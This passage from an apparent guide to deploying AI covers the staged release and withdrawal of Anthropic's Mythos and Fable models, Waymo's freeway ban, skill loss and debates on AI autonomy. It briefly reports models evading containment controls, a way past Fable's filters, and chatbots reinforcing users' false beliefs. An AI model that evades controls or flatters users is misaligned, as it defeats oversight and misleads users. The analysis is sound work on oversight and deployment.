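In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations that maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. They were its first external users, and they got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* that they could use the model for defensive security work and would share what they learned with the rest of the industry. Anthropic did not plan to make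 the preview generally available.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The listed price was $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it produced.

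Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by early June. The model had found a flaw in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining.

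Finding flaws soon stopped being the hardest part of the job. Partners also had to verify each flaw, report it to the software's maintainers, and repair it. A flaw remains dangerous until it is repaired, so the number of flaws repaired would be a better measure of the programme than the number found.

On 9 June, Anthropic released the next model of this class in two versions. It gave the Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. The public got Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a rival's model. When a filter detected such a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. Anthropic also required all business customers of both versions to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate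 attacks.

A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for such a release. Testers had, however, been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks. Outsiders offered prizes had found no general way past them in over 1,000 hours, though the UK's AISI had made some progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic may have had good reasons to change its assessment, but a developer should publish the standard its safeguards must meet before announcing that they meet it.

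Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to show how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It trained a new filter that blocked the researchers' method more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the order, and Fable returned on 1 July.

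Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that a narrow way around the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. If weaker models could do everything described in the report, withdrawing Fable prevented little harm. But Anthropic could have limited the disruption if it had been able to separate the users covered by the order from everyone else. A developer should build ways to restrict access by customer, country and model capability before it needs them.

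### The cost of diverting harmless requests

Anthropic set Fable's filters to catch many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through. At launch, the filters diverted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions, which could still mean up to 50,000 sessions in every million. If 1,000 of those million sessions were malicious and the filters caught them all, 49,000 of the 50,000 affected sessions, or 98%, would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

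Sending a request to a weaker model does much less harm than refusing it, since Opus 4.8 could answer most questions well. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the filters affected users. An accountant might never trigger one, while a biologist paying for Fable would often get Opus instead, because Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. The filter that Anthropic added before Fable's return also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

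Users who do not know that a weaker model has answered may trust the answer too much or waste hours rewriting the question. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 as Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* reported that some safeguards against copying the model were at first invisible. After developers complained, Anthropic admitted it had made the wrong trade-off and moved towards telling users when a request is diverted. Honest users, who far outnumber attackers, need to know which model they are relying on, even though telling them gives attackers a hint about what the filters catch.

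### Whether selected access favours large organisations

One objection to Glasswing is that it gave some of the world's richest companies a powerful tool and left their smaller competitors without it. The security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners. Their rivals Zscaler and SentinelOne were not among those named, although shares in all four had fallen when news of the model leaked. A firm with early access can sell better protection and learn sooner how the new models will change its business.

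Anthropic selected the second group partly by how much damage an attack on each member could do. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This rule favours large organisations almost by definition, but the benefits can spread well beyond them. Giving the model to a dentist with three computers would achieve very little, but when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, the dentist gets the repair too.

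The case for giving defenders a head start also depends on time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Less than five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had Critical hacking ability, so defenders had little time to repair software before a second company had such a model. Opening access to everyone in April would have let attackers use the model during those months too.

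Some people doubted the danger was as great as Anthropic suggested. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the launch with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to withhold its GPT-2 model while publicising fears about it. Warning that a product is too powerful to sell also promotes it effectively. But outsiders can check a security flaw once its fix is public, so Anthropic's claims are easier to test than predictions about how people might misuse a text generator.

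On balance, the head start justified choosing a few organisations at first, but it would not justify favouring the same group indefinitely. Organisations can now apply for Mythos through the verification programmes, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists lower prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A scan using 100 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens would now cost $1,200, down from $3,750 at the preview's price. An open application process with published criteria answers much of the objection, provided that small hospitals and volunteer software projects can complete it without a legal department.

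### Weights that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. If the developer later discovers a dangerous fault, it can take down the download page and change the licence, but existing copies will keep working.

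Most of the safeguards in staged release depend on the developer hosting the model. A developer that does so can quickly add a filter for every user, look for suspicious accounts and divert risky requests. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the developer will not see how that copy is used. Publishing weights therefore cannot be undone, and vetting the first recipients helps only until one of them passes on a copy.

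Permanence also benefits honest users. A clinic with a downloaded model can keep patients' records on its own machines, and it can't lose the model overnight to an order or business decision, the way Fable's customers did. Independent researchers can examine how the model works. For a model without seriously dangerous abilities, these benefits may well outweigh the loss of control.

Developers should host a model first and publish its weights last, if at all. Before publishing them, the developer should test the model with its safeguards removed and after people have retrained it to try to make it dangerous, since some recipients will do both. Months of hosted use without trouble are reassuring about accidents but much less so about misuse, because the filters were working throughout. An organisation that uses downloaded weights can still withdraw the model from its own staff, so it needs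 a procedure for doing so.

### Reducing autonomy in one setting

Withdrawal can cover only part of a product. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reported that three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101. Another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

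The order applied only in California, but Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the other affected areas as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Waymo also planned to continue testing with trained specialists. The same cars could therefore work without a driver in the city but with much less autonomy on freeways.

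Pausing freeway driving was better targeted than switching off every car, because the construction closures that caused the trouble were on freeways. Extending the pause to other states also made sense, since cars that misread a closure in California would probably misread one in Arizona.

The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May. In June, the company tried to fix the problem by recalling thousands of cars that might drive past ramp-closure signs (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). After freeway service resumed, cars entered closures again. This time the DMV will keep its restriction until Waymo shows that its correction works. Its tests should include many staged closures with different signs, cones and lighting, because ordinary driving produces too few closures to test a repair quickly.

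The boundary may also be too narrow. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported two more recalls after the ban, one for each problem named in the title. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) put the number of cars at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet. The second problem was that cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Officers also direct traffic on city streets, so keeping the cars off freeways would not prevent it. Whoever restricts a system should work out where the fault could occur, not only where it was first seen.

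### A checklist for widening, holding or pulling back

The firm can use the same approach with its invoice agent. It might start the agent on last year's invoices, then let it prepare payments, and later let it pay regular suppliers up to $500. If the agent starts misreading foreign invoices, the firm can return those to a clerk and leave the domestic ones with the agent.

The firm should set its figures and choose who decides before each step, while nobody yet depends on the new arrangement. It should widen access only when every sign in the "Widen" column is present. One sign under "Pull back" is enough to restrict the system wherever that fault could occur, and the firm can investigate afterwards.

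| What to check | Widen | Hold | Pull back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour so far | Enough tasks without serious harm to rule out the failure rate set beforehand | New kinds of unwanted action, even if minor | The system gets past a barrier or carries on after an order to stop |
| Earlier faults | Repairs work on new cases | Repairs work only on replays of old cases | A fault returns after its repair |
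| Supervision | Reviewers catch planted errors, and staff answer alerts in time | Nobody has measured the catch rate since the last change of model | Monitoring fails, or nobody can stop the system quickly |
| Protection against misuse | Outside testers find no serious way past the filters, and few honest users lose service | Filters divert many legitimate requests | Someone finds a reliable way to do serious harm |
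| The next group or setting | Tests cover its users, tools and conditions | It involves something that nobody has tried | Early use there causes harm that the tests did not predict |
| The way back | Staff have practised narrowing access, and users have another way to work | The step is irreversible, as with publishing weights, and doubts remain | Errors are building up faster than people can undo them |

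## What is owed to users and to others affected

An AI system can do harm while working as intended, so a deployer can pass every check for widening access and still leave people worse off. A clerk who leaves the invoices to an agent for two years may forget how to process them. A lonely customer may come to depend on a chatbot that is always available. If the agent pays a fraudster, the firm may blame whichever clerk clicked "approve". A supplier whose payment the agent freezes never agreed to deal with it. The deployer has obligations to all of these people, and those obligations can conflict.

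### Preserving skill

An employer that brings in AI changes what its staff practise, usually without asking them. Staff who lose a skill become worse at catching the AI's mistakes and at working without it, as Fable 5's customers suddenly had to in June. They may also struggle to find another job. But not every skill is worth preserving. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who use GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars have not been disempowered. A firm should concentrate on preserving the skills its staff would need if the AI were wrong or unavailable.

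The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to help spot growths. The software switched on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate in 648 unaided examinations was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%, no better than before its introduction.

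Other changes may explain part of this fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did about 74% more examinations. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, which can happen by chance after an unusually good spell. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors had lost skill.

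A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often each doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9% of examinations before using AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the first and last figures were about the same. The six experienced doctors' rates barely changed (28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%).

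Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off, but that would not help a hospital that keeps using AI. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a smaller loss. It excluded polyps under 5 mm, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five percentage points.

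Beginners risk never acquiring the skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required an unfamiliar code library, and let half of them use an AI assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster, and scored about four points lower on a 27-point quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise AI. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

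Results also varied greatly with how people used the assistant.

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
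| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

Later studies found similar losses. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a programming task, against 69% for those without it, but they remembered less about their work, and the gap in memory was the same 48 hours later. In a quiz, 41% of the AI group could not recall a single line of their own code, compared with 4% of the others. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), Balepur, Baumler and colleagues had 54 students build a simple web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. The agent's users built better games but understood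 them less. Even those who approved the agent's changes file by file scored lower on comprehension than the average chatbot user. If this holds for other work, a clerk who only reviews an agent's bookkeeping will understand the books less well than one who does some of it.

The effect extends beyond programming. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu et al., 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading. People did better with AI, then did worse and gave up more readily once they had to work without it. But nearly all these experiments measured effects over hours or days, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Programmers who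 showed signs of using AI in place of practice tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those on the rosters of elite contests.

AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed some of them to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Students who had the AI write for them submitted much better essays on the day, but lost that advantage when they wrote without AI a week later.

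Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that randomly steered some learners towards using AI as a tutor, for example by withholding answers. Test scores rose in four of them. These experiments are better evidence than the table because the learners did not choose how to use the AI. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), a small randomised trial, students learned more from an AI system that made them write and debug code than from an ordinary chatbot built on the same model.

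The firm could therefore have its agent ask trainees to propose an accounting entry before showing them its own. The firm should also test clerks without AI before introducing the agent, and again every few months. Reserving some days for work without AI may not be enough, since the Polish doctors had such days and their unaided detection still fell.

### Trust and attachment

People tell chatbots about their marriages, debts and illnesses, and many act on the replies. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper, treats an assistant's conduct as a matter between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. On this account, an assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of these parties at another's expense. A companion app that makes users feel guilty about logging off, so that they keep paying, favours its developer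 over its users.

Sharma and colleagues used a model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude, so that nobody had to read private messages. The model rated the potential for three dangers, which were that a user would come to believe something false, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their own values. Severe potential was most common for false beliefs, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed some potential for one of the three dangers.

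The AI usually agreed with false beliefs the user already suspected were true, for instance that relatives were conspiring against them, and rarely invented such beliefs itself. In other conversations, users asked what to text a partner and apparently sent the AI's words unchanged. Some regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me".

These figures mostly measure potential harm, because the researchers could seldom see what users did next. Anthropic was also studying its own product. For a deployer, the most important finding is that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to conversations in general. A company that trains its model on such ratings, or reports them to its board as proof of quality, may be rewarding behaviour it should prevent. It could instead ask a sample of users a month later whether they are glad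 they took the advice.

Trials of heavy use are less conclusive. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. People who spent longer with it ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so a bad month could have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. Average loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the study had no comparison group that avoided chatbots, so the holidays or the season could explain both changes.

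The researchers assigned conversation topics at random. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those who could choose their topics, but less dependent on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal topics were associated with greater dependence. A deployer therefore can't assume that only products sold as companions carry this risk.

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and that the benefit recurred over a week. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises research on users of such apps, many of whom describe their chatbot as a friend and a source of support. One group, the "satisfied dependents", reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. A deployer that measured only one of these effects would miss either the benefit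 or the harm to this group.

Adults can reasonably accept that trade, but children are much less able to judge it. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a companion service, alleging that her 14-year-old son had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots before he took his own life. Other families also sued. The company barred under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters in late 2025, and early in 2026 it agreed to settle several of the cases, so courts will not decide in those cases whether the chatbots caused the harm. Even so, the company let teenagers form attachments and added its strongest protection only after families sued. A service that might attract children should check ages and test its responses to talk of self-harm before it launches.

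For adult users, a deployer can avoid features whose only purpose is to prolong a conversation, and can let them set their own limits. When someone asks the assistant to judge their marriage, it can ask what they want from the marriage before giving an opinion.

### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator protects the technology because, as the nearest person, they take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control room light showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve had stuck open. The operators took much of the blame, although they had no direct indication of the valve's position.

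Blame is harder to assign when the operator has also done something wrong. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge the company. The National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the main cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against complacency. She was at fault, but people are reliably bad at the job Uber had given her, which was to watch a machine that almost never needs intervention.

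Somebody should still be responsible, because otherwise a company could blame the machine for everything. In a 2024 case, Air Canada suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to compensate the customer. Naming a responsible person also helps before anything goes wrong, because staff know whom to warn and that person knows they will have to explain any failure.

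The two positions are compatible if a firm separates having to answer for a failure from deserving blame for it. Suppose a clerk handles 400 approval prompts in a day and approves one that sends money to a fraudster. The firm has to compensate anyone who lost money, whoever was at fault. It should also name the manager who set the workload as the person who must explain what happened. Approval fatigue is well known, so that manager could have predicted that clerks would miss some bad payments.

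Whether the clerk deserves blame depends on what she could see and do. If the prompt showed only an account number, or if her bosses penalised slow work, she had no fair chance to stop the payment. If it clearly showed that the supplier's bank details had changed that morning and nobody had phoned to check, and she had time to call, she shares the blame. The developer also shares it if its software gave the firm no way to display that warning. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, but that nearly all the burden now falls on users.

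To apply this fairly, the firm needs a record of what each prompt displayed and how many the clerk had already handled that day. Clerks also need a way to report that they can no longer check properly. After a clerk reports this, the manager has to slow the agent down or accept responsibility for what gets through. A clerk who reports the problem at prompt 200 helps the firm. Managers who object that this gives careless clerks an excuse can still use the record to see who ignored a clear warning.

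### People who never chose the system

People who are affected by an AI system but don't use it, such as job applicants, patients and the targets of scams, did not agree to its terms of service and cannot switch to a rival product. Gabriel and colleagues count an assistant as misaligned if it serves its user at society's expense, so satisfying the user is not enough. People seriously affected by a system should at least know about it, be able to challenge its decisions and get a remedy if they are wronged.

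An applicant needs to know what the AI did, what information it used and whom to contact, so a passing mention of "automated tools" deep in a privacy policy is not useful notice. The right amount of notice depends on the risk. In the Polish colonoscopy project, patients did not have to give consent, because the AI was an approved, minimally invasive device and the project aimed to improve a health service. Not requiring consent is defensible for software that draws boxes on a screen, but a hospital could still easily tell patients about it. Norway's colonoscopy registry, which supplied the data for the Norwegian trial, informs patients in writing and lets them opt out of registration.

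European law already lets people contest some automated decisions. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions, such as when a contract requires such a decision, but the person can then still ask for human review, give their side and contest the result. European regulators have said that a company cannot avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the AI recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

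Appeals correct only the errors that people notice and have the energy to contest. If a screening system wrongly rejects 200 applicants and one in 20 appeals, 190 remain rejected even if every appeal succeeds. An employer should have someone re-examine a random sample of rejections without seeing the AI's verdict. It should also keep its records so that it can contact everyone affected if it finds a fault.

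Some people affected by an AI's advice can't be told about it. Sharma and colleagues found conversations in which Claude labelled users' partners "narcissistic" or "abusive" after hearing only one side, and some users ended relationships based on these judgments. The partner never learns that an AI gave an opinion, and the company can't tell them without breaking the user's confidence. Only the assistant can protect the partner, by acknowledging that it has heard one account and discussing particular actions instead of judging the partner's character. A rule against ever criticising an absent person would be a bad one, because the assistant still has to help users who describe real violence recognise the danger and find safety.

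People targeted by misuse need someone they can contact quickly. A woman who finds a fake nude image of herself online may have no account with the company whose model produced it. The US Take It Down Act (2025) requires platforms that host such images to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Developers could similarly accept reports from people who are not customers, preserve the relevant records and cut off the account used.

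### When the duties conflict

The most accurate arrangement can also erode skill fastest. On some tasks the AI does better alone than with a person, but when it works alone, nobody gets any practice. Keeping people in practice may harm others, though. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in about eight more examinations per 100 with AI than before they had it. If a hospital turned the AI off for 100 patients to give such doctors practice, around eight of those patients might leave with a polyp that the doctor would have found with AI.

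Future patients would benefit from the doctors' practice, but these eight would not, and they never volunteered. The hospital could have doctors practice on simulators and recorded examinations instead. It could also have the doctor inspect each stretch of bowel unaided, then turn on the AI for a second look before moving on. This would take longer, and neither trial tested it. Letting a trainee try first is easier with invoices, because the payment can wait. If no such arrangement is possible and an error could seriously hurt someone, the employer should use the accurate system and pay for practice elsewhere.

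Protecting users from attachment can hurt those already attached. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes research by Laestadius and colleagues in which users of the companion app Replika felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. A company that discovers its chatbot is fostering dependence should still act. But unless someone is in immediate danger, it should warn adult users, reduce the harmful features gradually and point people to human help. If a child is at risk, acting quickly matters more than ending the relationship gently.

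Deployers also face a conflict over how long to keep records. An applicant can't contest a decision if the employer has deleted the evidence, but if a companion service keeps every conversation, its users' secrets could be stolen or sold in a bankruptcy. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. When it announced the sale of its platform, it said that the accounts and data of under-18s would not pass to the buyer. Users should not have to depend on a promise made that late. A deployer can keep records of consequential decisions until the time for appeals has passed and delete intimate conversations much sooner unless the user wants them kept. Its terms can state from the start what will happen to both if the company is sold.

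## Whether to hand decisions to AI at all

Duties to staff, users and outsiders arise once somebody decides to give an AI a job. In public arguments about whether to give it the job at all, people often mix up three questions. The first is whether an AI may complete a task unattended, such as driving a taxi or matching a year's invoices. The second is whether it may make consequential decisions about people, such as who gets a loan. The third is whether it may govern, which means setting the aims and rules that everybody else must live under.

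| What the AI would do | What a mistake could do | What people should have in place beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a task | Spoil the work or cause an accident | Evidence of reliability, limits on access and a way to stop the system |
| Decide about people | Wrongly deny somebody a loan, a job or treatment | Notice, reasons and an appeal to a person who can change the result |
| Govern | Commit a whole population to aims it does not share | Public consent and a dependable way to take the power back |

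Evidence that an AI is accurate largely answers whether to give it a task, but it is much less help in deciding whether to let it govern. Even perfect predictions of what every tax would do could not settle whether voters should prefer lower taxes or better hospitals.

A system can also drift from one row to another without anyone deciding it should. An agent that freezes one suspicious payment is completing a task. If it starts freezing payments to most small suppliers, it is in effect deciding which of them stay in business. And if nearly every bank used the same model to approve business loans, the model's criteria would work like an economic policy that no parliament voted for.

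### The argument against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They collected claims about agents from research, product descriptions and news reports, sorted them under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and then asked how greater autonomy affects each value.

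Mitchell and colleagues start from the fact that language models make mistakes. An agent that acts on its own output can build one mistake on another, and steps that look safe individually can combine to do harm. The developers of a less autonomous agent choose which programs it can run, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. But an agent that writes new programs may open a route that nobody thought to block, and people have then given up control of the safeguards as well as the work. Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy can make agents more helpful and efficient, but they find no clear benefit in full autonomy.

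In a 1980 false alarm, computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error.

The attack on Hugging Face has since strengthened the argument about safeguards, because OpenAI's models got around controls that their developers had built to contain them. But a collection of claims can show only how risks might arise, not how large they are or whether the benefits outweigh them.

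The definition is also dated, because programming agents now routinely write and run code. Whether one counts as fully autonomous therefore depends on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints". An agent that works for a week inside a sealed computer stays within its constraints even if nobody supervises it, so it would not count. The paper's most convincing argument is against letting an agent change its own constraints, which is a much narrower prohibition than the title suggests.

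### When the person is the weaker safeguard

People exposed the 1980 false alarm because they had a second source of information and enough time to consult it. A clerk with only an account number and 48 seconds has neither. Anthropic's testers stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands.

The claim that risk rises as people give up control compares an autonomous system with a more closely supervised version of itself, but a deployer often has to choose between the system and the people who do the work now. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that supporters of handing over some decisions make this point with self-driving cars. They say that once the evidence shows the cars are safer than human drivers, it is logical for people to drive much less.

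Suppose drivers in a city seriously injure 500 people a year, and a driverless fleet covering the same journeys would seriously injure 200. Each year of delay would then mean 300 more serious injuries. The people hurt would never know that a different policy would have spared them, so the harm of withholding a better system is easy to overlook.

However, the cars all run the same software, so one fault could affect them all at once. A 1% chance each year of a shared failure that injured 10,000 people would add 100 expected injuries a year, and the fleet would still be safer than human drivers. Human drivers would be safer if the chance were above 3%. Ordinary mileage provides little evidence about such rare failures, so a city could sensibly start by using the cars for a tenth of journeys.

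Comparing error rates is not enough to settle whether AI should make decisions about people. A model may predict who will repay a loan better than any loan officer can, but rejected applicants are still owed reasons and an appeal. A bank could reasonably let the model make the initial decision, as long as its staff could overrule it.

### Combining autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would base the limit on a combination of properties. *What are AGI and superintelligence?* (Aguirre, 2025), a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, defines "full AGI" as a system that can do roughly all human intellectual work autonomously, at or above the level of top experts, and superintelligence as a system that goes far beyond that.

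The longer essay argues that developers should not combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. Systems with only one or two of these properties are easier to control. AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins but can do little else. A self-driving car operates autonomously, but only on the road. A chatbot can discuss almost anything but responds only when prompted. A system with all three properties could pursue almost any goal, work around obstacles and outperform the people trying to stop it.

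Aguirre illustrates the danger with two users of the same full AGI. A hospital could have it read every new medical paper, design treatments and run clinical trials. A crime syndicate could have it hack and blackmail thousands of victims at once, while the police were much slower to automate. He prefers "tool AI", which supports human decisions and stays under guaranteed control.

A deployer can apply this idea by limiting one of the three properties. A firm could let a very capable general model give advice on any subject without letting it act, or let it act alone in the accounts system with no other tools. These limits cover only the firm's own use, so someone else could still run the same model with every tool available.

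The usual reply is that limits fail if competitors ignore them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes this argument against a complete halt in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He still calls for slower progress so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

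Competition is a good reason to doubt that one company or country can solve the problem by stopping alone, but it does not show that a shared limit would fail. Each competitor can argue that stopping alone would not help because the others would continue, so they might all keep racing even if they would all prefer to slow down. A shared limit would need inspections that rivals trust, and no such inspections exist yet. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a modest start.

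The reply is also much weaker for ordinary deployers. For example, a hospital does not give a foreign rival control over the future by requiring a surgeon to approve an operation.

### How sensible delegations can add up

Even so, ordinary competition can push people aside without any race to superintelligence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI seized power and no model suddenly became much more capable.

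Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Voters and consumers influence them deliberately, but governments also need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers with wages to spend. They note that labour has received about 60% of American national output for over a century, while consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI did most of the work, money would by default no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

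Each step could look sensible to whoever took it. Suppose 100 firms can each save $100,000 a year by replacing people who make a certain kind of decision. Each firm that does this also causes $300,000 of harm, spread evenly over the 100 firms, because its former employees buy less. A firm that acts alone bears only $3,000 of that harm, so it gains $97,000. If all 100 do it, each saves $100,000 but loses $300,000, a net loss of $200,000. A firm that held back while the other 99 went ahead would do even worse, losing $297,000 and saving nothing.

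The effects could then reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI could lobby against rules that protect human work. Parents might stop paying to train their children for jobs that AI seems likely to take, which would make replacing people easier. In the milder outcome, people would stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until some people could not afford necessities.

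People could also lose influence because they no longer understand the institutions around them. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari's biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Parliament might still vote on a budget, but its members would have to trust an AI's account of what was in it.

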